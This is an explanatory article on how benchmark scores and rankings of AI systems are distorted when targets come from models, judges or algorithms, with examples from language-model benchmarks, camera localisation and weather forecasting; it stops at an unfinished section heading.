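# Evaluating AI systems against targets that models or pipelines produced

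## What does it mean for an evaluation target to be processed?

An evaluation of an AI system compares the system's output with a target: a correct label, a reference answer, a measured quantity or a grader's verdict. Sometimes people observe the target directly, as when a forecaster reads a thermometer. Often they can't, or it would cost too much, so they use a target produced by a language model, an estimation algorithm or a rule for combining several people's opinions. This is a processed target. Language-model benchmarks, weather forecasting and computer vision rely on such targets. The difficulty is that a score against a processed target measures both the quality of the system and its resemblance to whatever produced the target.

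AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows how a target becomes processed. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers from authoritative publications, then filtered and revised them. People only reviewed and validated the results. The 36 models under test answered from memory, without tools, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each reply by comparing it with GPT-5's answer. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first, and each point it earned means that Gemini judged its reply equivalent to GPT-5's reading of a document.

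That may be a good way to award points. GPT-5 had the documents in front of it when it wrote the key, which is a large advantage over a model answering from memory, and the team picked Gemini because its grades matched manual grading better than those of three other candidates, including GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the questions might suit models related to GPT-5. GPT-5 tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the most correct answers, at 39%, but that score doesn't show whether GPT-5 knew more or benefited from its role in writing the test. To find out, someone would have to write a second set of questions and answers by other means and test the models again. If only the answer key is in doubt, a simpler experiment called a reference swap is enough, in which the systems' outputs stay fixed and only the target is replaced.

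### The parts of an evaluation

One question from the test is enough to show the parts. The item is the question itself: what is the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place? The system output is whatever the tested model replies. The target is 24.8. A scoring rule turns the reply and the target into a grade, and here the rule is Gemini plus a page of instructions, under which "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect and an admission of ignorance counts as no attempt. Finally a summary score boils thousands of grades down to one number. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, it is

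$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},$$

so a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8.

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, makes the same division. A dataset holds inputs and targets, a "solver" produces the output, a "scorer" grades it, and metrics summarise the grades. A model can be used at any of these points. In AA-Omniscience, for example, GPT-5 supplied the items and the targets, and Gemini applied the scoring rule.

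The target and the scoring rule are harder to separate when the answer is longer than a number, because an essay has no single correct value like 24.8. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades outputs or chooses between them, may then work from a list of criteria or from only the question. Its verdict replaces the reference answer, so the verdict counts as a target too.

Model grading is now ordinary practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, describes automatic grading as "often by an LLM". It recommends that evaluators check the grades against human judgements on a representative sample. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* published by the company Artificial Analysis, its headline index combines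 nine tests. A model does some or all of the grading in five of them, which together make up 60% of the index's weight.

### Five routes

Models and algorithms get into the target in five main ways.

1. A model writes the answer. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the mathematics and reasoning questions of MT-Bench, a well-known conversation test, and Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found 15 of the 40 to be wrong or inconsistent.
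2. A model gives the verdict. In one of the standard scorers that the UK AI Security Institute ships with Inspect, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader.
3. An algorithm estimates or smooths a physical quantity. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, score forecasts against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines historical observations with an earlier version of a physics-based forecasting model.
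4. A rule merges annotators' answers. Krumdick and colleagues collected three expert opinions on each model response, kept the majority view and dropped the 14% of cases where the experts reached no consensus or agreed only that they were unsure.
5. Models select or correct the items. For the hard version of the physics test CritPt, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems (of 70) that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

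The last of these leaves every individual answer alone and still changes the score, because the seven models' strengths determine which problems remain.

A single evaluation can combine these routes. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, uses the Portuguese-language model Sabiá-4 to write the grading criteria and grade the answers, and Sabiá-4 is also one of the 21 models ranked. *BLUEX v2* acknowledges the possible circularity but notes that the criteria are based on the exams' official expected answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), on the automatic grading of machine-written reports, warns that a system and its grader can also share an underlying model, or just a similar prompt, by accident.

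Almost every measurement involves some processing, even a thermometer reading, so calling a target "processed" is not a criticism. The concern is whether the process resembles the systems under test. *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation* (Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for a task where software must work out from a photograph where the camera stood. People can't record thousands of camera positions by hand, so a reference algorithm computes them, and the benchmark then measures how closely each method replicates that algorithm. Methods that work in a similar way can also replicate its imperfections.

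### Gold and silver labels

A gold label is one that a benchmark's makers treat as correct, usually because people wrote or approved it. A silver label comes from a model or an automatic procedure and takes the place of a gold one. The phrase "silver standard" was in use in biomedical text mining by the time *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011) contrasted it with the hand-made "gold standard corpus". The paper's silver corpus covered 100,000 abstracts, while hand annotation covered a few thousand documents at most. Four partners' programs marked genes, chemicals, diseases and species in the abstracts, and the corpus kept a mark if at least two programs agreed on it.

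The terms "gold" and "silver" don't measure accuracy, and people use them loosely. The instructions to the AA-Omniscience grader use "gold target", a term that the human review partly justifies, for GPT-5's answer. A gold label can also be processed. A majority vote among three financial professionals is gold by any normal standard, but it is processed because a voting rule produced it.

### Noise, leakage and bad metrics

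Processed targets are easy to confuse with three more familiar problems.

Ordinary label noise consists of the random typing errors and misreadings found in any answer key. Suppose one system is right on 80% of items and another on 70%, and that 5% of the key is wrong at random. If neither system happens to match the wrong entries, they score 76% and 66.5%. Both scores drop and the gap narrows slightly, but the order stays the same. Now suppose the weaker system makes exactly the mistakes that are in the key, perhaps because a closely related model wrote the key. It gets credit for them and scores 75%, one point behind the stronger system. With 6% of the key wrong, it would be ahead. These mistakes are shared errors, meaning that the system and the target are wrong in the same way on the same items more often than chance would produce. A larger test reduces the influence of random noise on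 the order but doesn't remove the advantage that shared errors give.

Leakage means that test items got into a system's training data, which can happen even if all the test's answers are true. Artificial Analysis guarded against leakage in the current version of AA-Omniscience by dropping the 600 questions it had published, and it also corrected some ordinary label errors. Circularity can occur without leakage. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) give the example of BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. If the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest became the definition of relevance, BM25 would score perfectly on its top ten, even though it has no training data to contaminate.

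The weather models are an intermediate case. GraphCast, one of the AI systems that Biegert and colleagues compare, learned from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2019, and the test uses forecasts for 2020, so no test day was in the training data. But GraphCast learned to predict ERA5, quirks included, while the physics-based model in the comparison did not.

A poor metric would distort results even if every answer in the key were beyond dispute. On the Omniscience Index, a model that declined every question would score zero and, as Jackson and colleagues point out, would have placed 4th of 36. The scoring rule can also be faulty. The grader's instructions, for example, count 1.75 as correct when the target is 1.73 metres, which looks like a mistake.

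### Levels, differences and rankings

Whether a processed target is good enough depends on what claim the score has to support. The claim may be about an absolute level ("this model answers 36% of such questions correctly"), a difference between two systems, or a ranking. Many safety claims are about a level, for instance that fewer than one in a hundred attempts gets harmful output from a model.

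A change that affects all systems alike disturbs their score levels more than the differences between them or their ranking. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* shows most models scoring lower on the revised AA-Omniscience simply because the revision removed questions that had become too easy. A uniformly harsh grader similarly lowers every system's score by about the same amount, which makes the levels wrong but preserves the differences and the ranking. A change of scale can alter the differences and still preserve the ranking. When Artificial Analysis changed how it fits Elo ratings (scores built from head-to-head comparisons) on one of its office-work tests, the ratings shifted but the order stayed largely the same.

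A target that suits one of two systems distorts the measured difference between them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares the leading European physics-based model with a version of the AI model GenCast trained on ERA5. GenCast misses about as many heat records as the physics-based model when the target is the starting state of the European operational forecasts, but far fewer when the target is ERA5.

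Rankings can be less reliable than absolute scores. A target that is off by two points in either direction, depending on the system, is accurate enough to support the claim that a model scores about 70%, but not to order ten models that lie a point apart. Dietz and colleagues found a severe case of this with search systems from a public competition. They used Umbrela, a model-based relevance grader, both to reorder each system's results and to score the reordered results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1, while human assessors put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela's scores were far too high, and they left hardly any room at the top of the scale to tell the systems apart.

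### Two measures of agreement

Researchers usually defend a processed target by showing that it agrees with people, and two statistics recur.

Cohen's kappa measures how often two labellers agree, after a deduction for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two graders each mark 80% of answers correct. If they marked at random at those rates, they would agree on 68% of answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

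Kappa is much more informative than raw agreement because it deducts the agreement expected by chance. Krumdick and colleagues use it to show how strongly a reference answer influences a judge model. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges reached a kappa of 0.69 with human annotators when given an expert-written reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a reference that people had deliberately made wrong. But kappa counts disagreements without regard to which models they benefit. Two judges can both score 0.69 against people even if one spreads its mistakes evenly across model families and most of the other's mistakes favour a single family.

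Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems. Take every possible pair of systems and find the share $d$ that the two rankings put in opposite order. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = 1 - 2d,$$

which gives 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and a value near 0 for unrelated ones. In the Umbrela experiment, people and the model disagreed about the order of 18% of pairs, which corresponds to a tau of 0.64. On the original systems, before Umbrela had reordered anything, they disagreed on less than half as many pairs, so tau was above 0.82.

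High agreement on rankings does not imply high agreement on labels. Dietz and colleagues cite work on conversational systems in which rankings correlated perfectly (by Spearman's measure, a relative of tau) while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. Tau also gives every pair of systems the same weight, although the comparisons that matter most are among the leaders. *DoGMaTiQ* repeats a warning that clearly bad systems can inflate the correlation because they are easy to place below good ones. With ten systems, a target that swaps first and second place but gets everything else right still has a tau of 0.96, because only one of the 45 pairs is wrong.

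## When does an imperfect target change a ranking?

Shared errors can put two systems in the wrong order, depending on how many each system shares with the target and how far apart the systems really are. For questions with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam, a short formula gives the exact effect.

### Two possible answers

Let $a$ be the share of items that a system really gets right, and $t$ the share that the target gets right. With two possible answers per item, the system earns a point when it and the target are both right or both wrong, because two wrong answers must match. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on a share $at$ of the items and both wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-t)$.

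Mistakes are seldom independent, if only because some items are hard for everyone. Let $c$ be the covariance between the system being right and the target being right, which is the share of items where both are right minus $at$. For given values of $a$ and $t$, any extra overlap in right answers brings an equal extra overlap in wrong ones, so $c$ enters twice:

$$\text{agreement} = at + (1-a)(1-t) + 2c.$$

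When $c$ is zero, the expected score simplifies to $(2t-1)a + (1-t)$, a straight line in $a$. It slopes upward as long as the target is right more than half the time, so the better system still gets the higher expected score. The expected gap between two systems is their true gap multiplied by $2t-1$, a factor that *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) also derives. Against a target that is 90% accurate, a true lead of 4 points becomes 3.2.

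As the gap shrinks, the number of items needed for a given level of reliability grows with the inverse square of the gap, according to a standard bound that Dorner and Hardt use. A 90% accurate target therefore needs about 1.6 times as many items as a perfect one, and a 75% accurate target needs four times as many. An older paper by Lam and Stork, *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, also assumes independent mistakes and calculates how many noisy labels are worth one perfect label.

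The straight-line relationship holds for accuracy but not for some other metrics. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) identifies which loss functions for ranking documents keep the order of systems under this kind of noise.

Now suppose that system A is truly better than system B but that B's mistakes overlap more with the target's. B scores higher when

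$$2(c_B - c_A) > (2t-1)(a_A - a_B).$$

The left side is B's advantage from shared errors, and the right side is A's shrunken lead. If every system had the same covariance with the target, the left side would be zero and the ranking would stay the same, however large that covariance was.

Suppose a target is 90% accurate. System A is 92% accurate, and its errors are independent of the target's. System B is 88% accurate, and two-thirds of its errors are on items the target also gets wrong.

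| System | True accuracy | Wrong together with the target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.8% | 83.6% |
| B | 88% | 8% | 94% |
| Perfect system | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Copy of the target | 90% | 10% | 100% |

B beats A by more than ten points and also beats a system that never makes a mistake. Far less overlap would have put it ahead of A. If B shared just 3 of the target's 10 points of error, it would score 84% and narrowly beat A. By chance alone, it would share 1.2 points.

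Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated the same effect. A classifier whose true accuracy was 80% scored 74% against a 90% accurate reference when their errors were independent, and 90% when it shared all the reference's errors. With a 70% accurate reference, a classifier that was no better than chance but shared the reference's errors scored as high as 0.65 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance performance and 1 is perfect.

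Medical researchers face this problem when they check a new diagnostic test against an older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the new test detects 80% of cases and the older test detects 50%. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96% of cases.

Correcting the score afterwards is easy only if the errors are independent. Solving the straight-line equation for $a$ gives A's true score of 92%, but gives B an impossible 105%.

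### The items that decide the order

Two systems that give the same answer to an item gain or lose together, so only the items on which they differ can affect their order. Let $u$ be the share of items that only A gets right and $v$ the share that only B gets right, and let $t_u$ and $t_v$ be the target's accuracy on those two groups. A's measured lead is then

$$(2t_u-1)\,u - (2t_v-1)\,v.$$

If A's mistakes in the example are also independent of B's, the two systems differ on about 18% of the items. The target is right on only a third of the items where only A is right, but on 98% of those where only B is right. The target's overall accuracy of 90% does not show this difference, so a general accuracy check is weak evidence about a particular comparison. Checking the target on the items where the two systems disagree could reveal more.

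Dorner and Hardt show that the better system keeps its expected lead whenever the target is at least as accurate on the items that only the better system gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right (and is better than chance on both). They think this usually holds. The items a good system gets wrong tend to be difficult, so labellers make more mistakes on them, and the worse system then loses credit for items that only it got right. The condition can fail if, for example, the worse system trained on part of the test set and learned its label errors. The chance of picking the better system then falls towards zero as the test grows.

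An evaluator can sometimes rule out a reversal without knowing which items are wrong. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) proves that two systems can't change places if the gap between their scores is larger than the sum of the shifts in those scores. The paper rescored fixed predictions under different legitimate evaluation rules and found 13 reversals in 57 checks, mostly between systems that were statistically tied. Systems that don't meet the theorem's condition may still keep their order if their scores shift in the same direction. In the example above, A's score moved by 8.4 points and B's by 6, for a total of 14.4. The gap between them was only 4 points, so the theorem doesn't rule out a reversal.

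If only the target's overall accuracy is known, the guarantee is weaker still. A binary target that is 90% accurate can raise or lower any system's score by up to 10 points, so it is certain to rank two systems correctly only if they are more than 20 points apart. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that leading models often differ by a few points at most. Without further assumptions, a target would have to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time, for every model, to guarantee their correct order. That is a worst case, but it explains how a judge with 85% agreement can still rank the leading models incorrectly.

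### When systems overtake the target

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that an answer key limits the performance an evaluation can measure. A search engine gets a perfect score if it ranks every document that the key marks as relevant above all the others. It loses points for returning a relevant document that the key omits. So if a language model writes the key, a system scores best by reproducing that model's judgements, and a better model will score lower.

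The two-answer formula shows how steeply scores can fall as accuracy rises. Suppose several systems are right on every item the target gets right, and also on some that it gets wrong. Each of those additional correct answers is marked wrong, so a system's score is $1-(a-t)$. With a 90% accurate target, a 92% accurate system scores 98%, a 96% accurate system scores 94% and a perfect one scores 90%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reverses the entire ranking of these systems.

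As evidence on how realistic that is, Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that a more accurate classifier is usually right on most of the items a less accurate one gets right. They also tested a reference swap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They took the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024 and replaced the correct answers with those of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the test. The ranking changed heavily but didn't reverse completely. Llama 3 was one of the ten models, so it scored 100% against its own answers.

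Soboroff and two colleagues saw a related effect in an experiment published in 2001, in which they labelled as relevant a random selection of the documents that TREC's competing systems had ranked highly. The best systems looked like the worst against this target. Aslam and Savell later explained why. In one year of the competition, an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document, but only 3 had found each irrelevant one. The random selection therefore favoured systems that found the same documents as the others, and the best systems lost points for finding documents the others had missed.

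Human labels contain errors too, and some systems have long made fewer errors than the people labeling the data. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from email users or outside adjudicators contained more errors than the best spam filters made, even filters trained on labels from the same source. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021), crowdworkers checked both human labels and model outputs in entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right person or thing. They sometimes preferred the model's answer to the original annotator's. The checkers came from much the same pool of workers as the annotators, so their preferences are better evidence that the labels were unreliable than that the models were right.

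An imperfect target makes high benchmark scores ambiguous. A system that scores 94% against a 90% accurate target must have reproduced the target's errors on at least 4% of the items, because correct answers alone can't take it above 90%. *TamilEOT* (2026) tests whether software can tell when someone on the telephone has finished talking. It estimates that its own labels are 97.1% accurate and warns that a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scores 86.1%, so label quality isn't yet the main limit.

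Soboroff concludes that the "super-human" scores reported on some benchmarks are measurement error. Other tests can still show a system outperforming people. As Soboroff allows, a model can beat most candidates on a standardised exam, because the candidates didn't write the answer key. But suspicion of "super-human" scores is often justified. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied models that rate the quality of classroom teaching. Some were "super-human" by the usual metrics, but methods that accounted for unreliable human labels revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in the ratings.

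The ceiling is also higher if the target's maker has information that the systems lack. Soboroff accepts a model-written key in that case, for instance if the model has learned from human judgements on the test's topics. The $t$ in the formula is the accuracy of the key's finished answers, so for a key like AA-Omniscience's it can be much higher than GPT-5's own accuracy on the test.

A check on past systems won't reveal when the ceiling has become a problem. Dietz and colleagues note that researchers usually validate model-based graders on systems that were state of the art when the test was built, although an evaluation is meant to identify the best future systems.

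### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, a system and a target can both be wrong and still disagree. The system then earns a point for a shared mistake only if it gives the same wrong answer. Let $m$ be the share of jointly wrong items on which the two wrong answers are identical. The formula becomes

$$\text{agreement} = at + c + m\,\big[(1-a)(1-t) + c\big].$$

Setting $m$ to 1 recovers the two-answer case. On a four-option test, $m$ is one third if the system's and the target's wrong answers are each random. For free-text answers, $m$ could be close to zero unless the system and the target share a misconception.

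This limits the reward for shared errors but doesn't remove it. Against the 90% accurate target, system B scores 86% even if it never gives the same wrong answer as the target, and A scores about 83%. B is still ahead because most of its mistakes are on items the target also gets wrong, where a correct answer would have earned nothing. To beat the perfect system, though, B has to give the same wrong answer as the target on more than half of the items they both get wrong.

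The effect at the ceiling is also weaker. Systems that are right everywhere the target is right now score $t + m(1-a)$. If they never repeat the target's wrong answers, they all score exactly $t$, even if their true accuracies are far apart. If they repeat some of them, the better systems again score lower. When a leaderboard's top entries cluster a few points below 100%, errors in the answer key may therefore be limiting their scores.

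The same reasoning applies when the target is a judge model's verdict. The ranking stays the same if the judge accepts one fixed share of correct answers from every system and a smaller fixed share of wrong ones. It can change if the judge accepts wrong answers from one system more often than from another. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested this with six systems answering questions about perovskite solar cells. Without reference answers, the judge Qwen3-14B gave first place to a model that worked from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. The judge accepted 67.9% of that model's wrong answers. Its ranking of the six systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.07 with the true ranking, compared with 0.73 when it had reference answers.

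The same paper shows that a judge can estimate overall accuracy well while misgrading many individual answers. One judge rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, but these errors nearly cancelled out, so its estimate of overall accuracy was 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%.

### How far rankings move in practice

Many corrections to targets barely change rankings. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rescored models that locate objects in images after people had validated the labels and added objects the original annotators missed. Scores generally fell, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, corrected the errors it found in its judge's verdicts on 50 images from five models, and no model moved by more than one place. A check this small can't rule out larger changes elsewhere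 in the benchmark.

The result of a robustness check depends on the kind of error it simulates. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped its judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on the judge's observed disagreements. The rankings barely changed, with average Spearman correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. But the random flips were unrelated to any particular system's mistakes, so they tested a case where the formula already predicts that the ranking will hold. The paper says the result doesn't rule out systematic bias.

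*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Removing the label errors from the test left the ranking unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, correcting the labels changed the ranking drastically, possibly because some models had learned the errors in the data used to develop them. The mislabelled images were too few to affect the overall order, but as models make fewer real mistakes, a fixed number of wrong labels accounts for more of the difference between them.

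### Measured quantities

Forecasts and sensor estimates are numbers, and a common way to score them is by squared error. Let $e$ be the system's error, meaning its output minus the truth, and let $E$ be the target's error. The difference between output and target is $e - E$, so the average squared difference is

$$\text{mean}(e^2) + \text{mean}(E^2) - 2\,\text{mean}(eE).$$

The first term is what the evaluation should measure. The second is the same for every system, so it can't affect the ranking. The third reduces the measured error of a system whose errors resemble the target's. If the third term is zero for two systems, the measured gap between them stays the same, whereas it shrinks in the case of two answers.

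Suppose forecast A has a true mean squared error of 1.0 and forecast B has 1.2, while the target's own error has a mean square of 0.5. If A's errors are unrelated to the target's, A scores 1.5 against the target. If B's errors have a mean product of 0.3 with the target's, which is a correlation of about 0.4, B scores 1.1 and ranks above A. A perfect forecast would score 0.5, and only a copy of the target would score zero.

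Weather forecasters often have this problem because they usually score forecasts against an "analysis", an estimate of the atmosphere's state that blends observations with an earlier forecast. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) explains that errors in a forecast for the next few hours are unlikely to be independent of errors in the analysis. The correlation is positive, so the forecast looks more skilful than it is. The paper suggests that direct observations may be the better target for detailed local forecasts, because they are independent of the model.

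### Smoothing

Smoothing can produce the same kind of error without any model in common. Suppose the truth is white noise, a series of unrelated values with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the target replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

$$y_i = \tfrac{1}{3}(x_{i-1} + x_i + x_{i+1}).$$

A system that reports every $x_i$ exactly differs from this target by $(x_{i-1} - 2x_i + x_{i+1})/3$, which has a mean square of $(1+4+1)/9$, or 0.667. A system that always reports zero differs from the target by $y_i$, which has a mean square of $3/9$, or 0.333, so the useless system has half the measured error of the exact one.

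The smoothing removes most of each swing, and the constant report leaves out the swings altogether, so the two make similar errors. A system that reported one third of each true value would do even better, with a squared error of 0.222. Tuning a system against this target would therefore make it understate every change.

People have good reason to smooth data, because measurements are noisy and many quantities, such as the temperature of a lake, change slowly. If the true value hardly changes over three measurements and their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the variance of the noise to a third with almost no distortion. The same averaging can badly distort a quantity that changes quickly. It reduces the height of a regular cycle that lasts 60 measurements by only about 0.4%, but completely removes a cycle that lasts three.

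Too little smoothing also does harm, and whether it is worse than too much depends on the quality of the measurements. *On the impact of observation error correlations in data assimilation* (2025) examines this for methods that combine observations with a model's prior estimate. At spatial scales where the observations are more accurate than the model, following them too loosely does more harm than following them too closely.

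Smoothing can reverse a ranking even when it brings the target closer to the truth. If we add independent measurement noise with a variance of 2 to the white-noise example, the raw measurements have a mean squared error of 2, and their three-point average has an error of only 1.33. But scoring against the average ranks the constant zero, with an error of 1, ahead of the exact report, with 1.33. Scoring against the raw measurements ranks the two correctly, with 2 for the exact report and 3 for the constant, because the measurement errors, though larger, are independent of both systems' errors.

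## What happens to rankings when the algorithm behind the target is replaced?

In the white-noise example, smoothing ranked a useless system above a perfect one. Real systems have swapped ranks for similar reasons in camera localisation and weather forecasting, where researchers can choose between two reputable algorithms for producing the target, and some have scored systems against each.

### Two ways to locate a camera

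Robots and augmented-reality headsets use camera localisation to find their position and orientation on an existing map. 7Scenes, a popular benchmark, consists of photographs of seven small indoor scenes. An answer usually counts as correct if it is within 5 cm and 5 degrees of the target.

The targets in 7Scenes come from KinectFusion, a program that uses images from a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows. KinectFusion fits each new depth image onto the 3D model it has built so far by choosing the camera position that minimises the distance in space between the new points and the model's surface. Small mistakes build up as the camera moves, and KinectFusion never goes back to correct them.

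The main alternative, structure-from-motion, works from ordinary colour photographs. It finds distinctive spots that appear in several photographs, such as the corner of a poster. Then it adjusts the camera positions and the spots' positions in space together until they fit the photographs. In its simplest form, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \lVert x_{ij} - \pi_i(X_j) \rVert^2,$$

where $X_j$ is the estimated position of spot $j$, $\pi_i(X_j)$ is the pixel where camera $i$ ought to see it, and $x_{ij}$ is the pixel where it actually appeared. This is called the reprojection error.

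Brachmann and colleagues used structure-from-motion to compute a second set of targets for 7Scenes and compared it with the KinectFusion set. Each set did better on the kind of error that its own algorithm minimises. In the Red Kitchen scene, for example, structure-from-motion cut the average reprojection error from 1.73 to 1.13 pixels, but across the benchmark, depth images from different viewpoints fit together more precisely with the KinectFusion targets. Visual inspection was also inconclusive, because KinectFusion gave sharper objects in the foreground and structure-from-motion lined up distant ones better. The two sets differ by centimetres. A person checking the results would probably miss that difference, but it matters a great deal when the threshold is 5 cm.

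### A reversal on 7Scenes

The choice of target reversed the ranking of two very different methods. Active Search, which was nearly ten years old at the time, matches distinctive spots in a photograph to spots on its map. DSAC* with depth uses a neural network and a depth image. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each located correctly.

| Method | KinectFusion target | Intermediate target | Structure-from-motion target |
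|---|---|---|---|
| Active Search | 68.7% | 79.5% | 98.5% |
| DSAC* with depth | 94.7% | 93.2% | 95.3% |

Active Search went from last place to first, with its score in the Pumpkin scene rising from 34.1% to 99.6%. DSAC* with depth fell from a clear lead to near the bottom, although its own score rose slightly.

The likely cause is that each method resembles one of the two reference algorithms. Active Search minimises a reprojection error, as structure-from-motion does, and uses the same type of visual feature to recognise spots. DSAC* with depth aligns points in space, as KinectFusion does. Results from another method with and without depth data were consistent with this. For both that method and DSAC*, the version without depth did better on the structure-from-motion target.

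However, this experiment changed the methods' outputs as well as the target, because Brachmann and colleagues rebuilt the methods' maps or retrained their networks for each set of camera positions. The intermediate target separates the two effects. To make it, they kept the KinectFusion positions for the training photographs and adjusted only the test positions to reduce the reprojection error. The methods' outputs therefore stayed fixed, and only the target changed.

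Changing the target raised Active Search's score by about 11 points, out of a total gain of 30, and lowered the score of DSAC* with depth by 1.5. This shifted the gap between them by about 12 points but didn't reverse their order. The full reversal also required new training positions. Part of Active Search's remaining gain may come from a better map rather than closer imitation of the reference algorithm, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

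The result still undermines some common beliefs about why different methods lead indoors and outdoors. Methods that learn a scene with the help of depth data had led the indoor benchmarks, and researchers attributed this to plain walls, which have few distinctive spots to match. Methods that match spots had led outdoors, supposedly because the learned methods couldn't handle large scenes. Brachmann and colleagues suggest that the rankings may instead reflect how the targets were made, since the indoor ones usually came from depth cameras and the outdoor ones from structure-from-motion. They could test this explanation only indoors, because the outdoor datasets lacked the necessary depth images.

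Researchers still use targets from structure-from-motion. *ImLoc* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 10 cm for its method on Cambridge Landmarks, an outdoor benchmark with such targets, against 11 cm for the best older method. A 1 cm lead would be weak evidence alone that ImLoc is more accurate, given how much a few centimetres mattered on 7Scenes, but its lead on three other benchmarks strengthens the case.

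### How a weather target is made

A weather forecast covers the whole globe, but weather stations don't. Forecasters therefore score against an analysis, the blend of observations and an earlier forecast described above. The procedure that produces it is data assimilation, and it runs in a cycle:

1. A physics-based model starts from the previous analysis and runs forward a few hours. This gives a first guess for every cell of a grid.
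2. The assimilation program compares the guess with new observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations.
3. It moves the guess towards each observation, according to how accurate it expects the two to be, and spreads the correction to nearby cells.
4. The result is the new analysis, and the next forecast starts from it.

For a single temperature, with $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$ as the error variances of the guess and the observation, step 3 comes down to

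$$\text{analysis} = \text{guess} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_o^2}\,(\text{observation} - \text{guess}).$$

If the guess is 20°C, a station reports 23°C, and the observation has twice the error variance of the guess, the analysis is 21°C.

This process smooths temperatures in several ways. When the guess misses a local peak, as in the example, the analysis keeps only part of the peak and spreads the correction over the surrounding area. Each grid cell also has just one temperature, so a mountain and the valley beside it may share a value.

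A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to past decades, which makes old and recent years comparable. ERA5, the reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, has a grid spacing of about 31 km. The centre also produces an operational analysis for its daily forecasts. Researchers usually take this from hour zero of its high-resolution forecast, HRES, and call it HRES-fc0. It has a spacing of about 9 km and uses a newer model and more observations. (The main text of *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* gives the two spacings the wrong way round, but its appendix has them right.)

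The two analyses can differ substantially for the same event. For Storm Ciarán, which struck northern Europe in November 2023, the peak wind was 34 metres per second in the operational analysis and 30 in ERA5. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of the storm made two days ahead. HRES predicted a peak of 36, and four AI models predicted 25 to 26. Against the operational analysis, HRES was off by 2 and the AI models by 8 or 9. Against ERA5, HRES was off by 6 and the AI models by 4 or 5, so the AI models rank ahead of HRES.

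The AI models were trained on ERA5 but fell well short of its peak. Physics-based forecasts from the ERA5 system didn't fall short in this way, so Charlton-Perez and colleagues doubt that the training data caused the shortfall.

### Which heat records happened?

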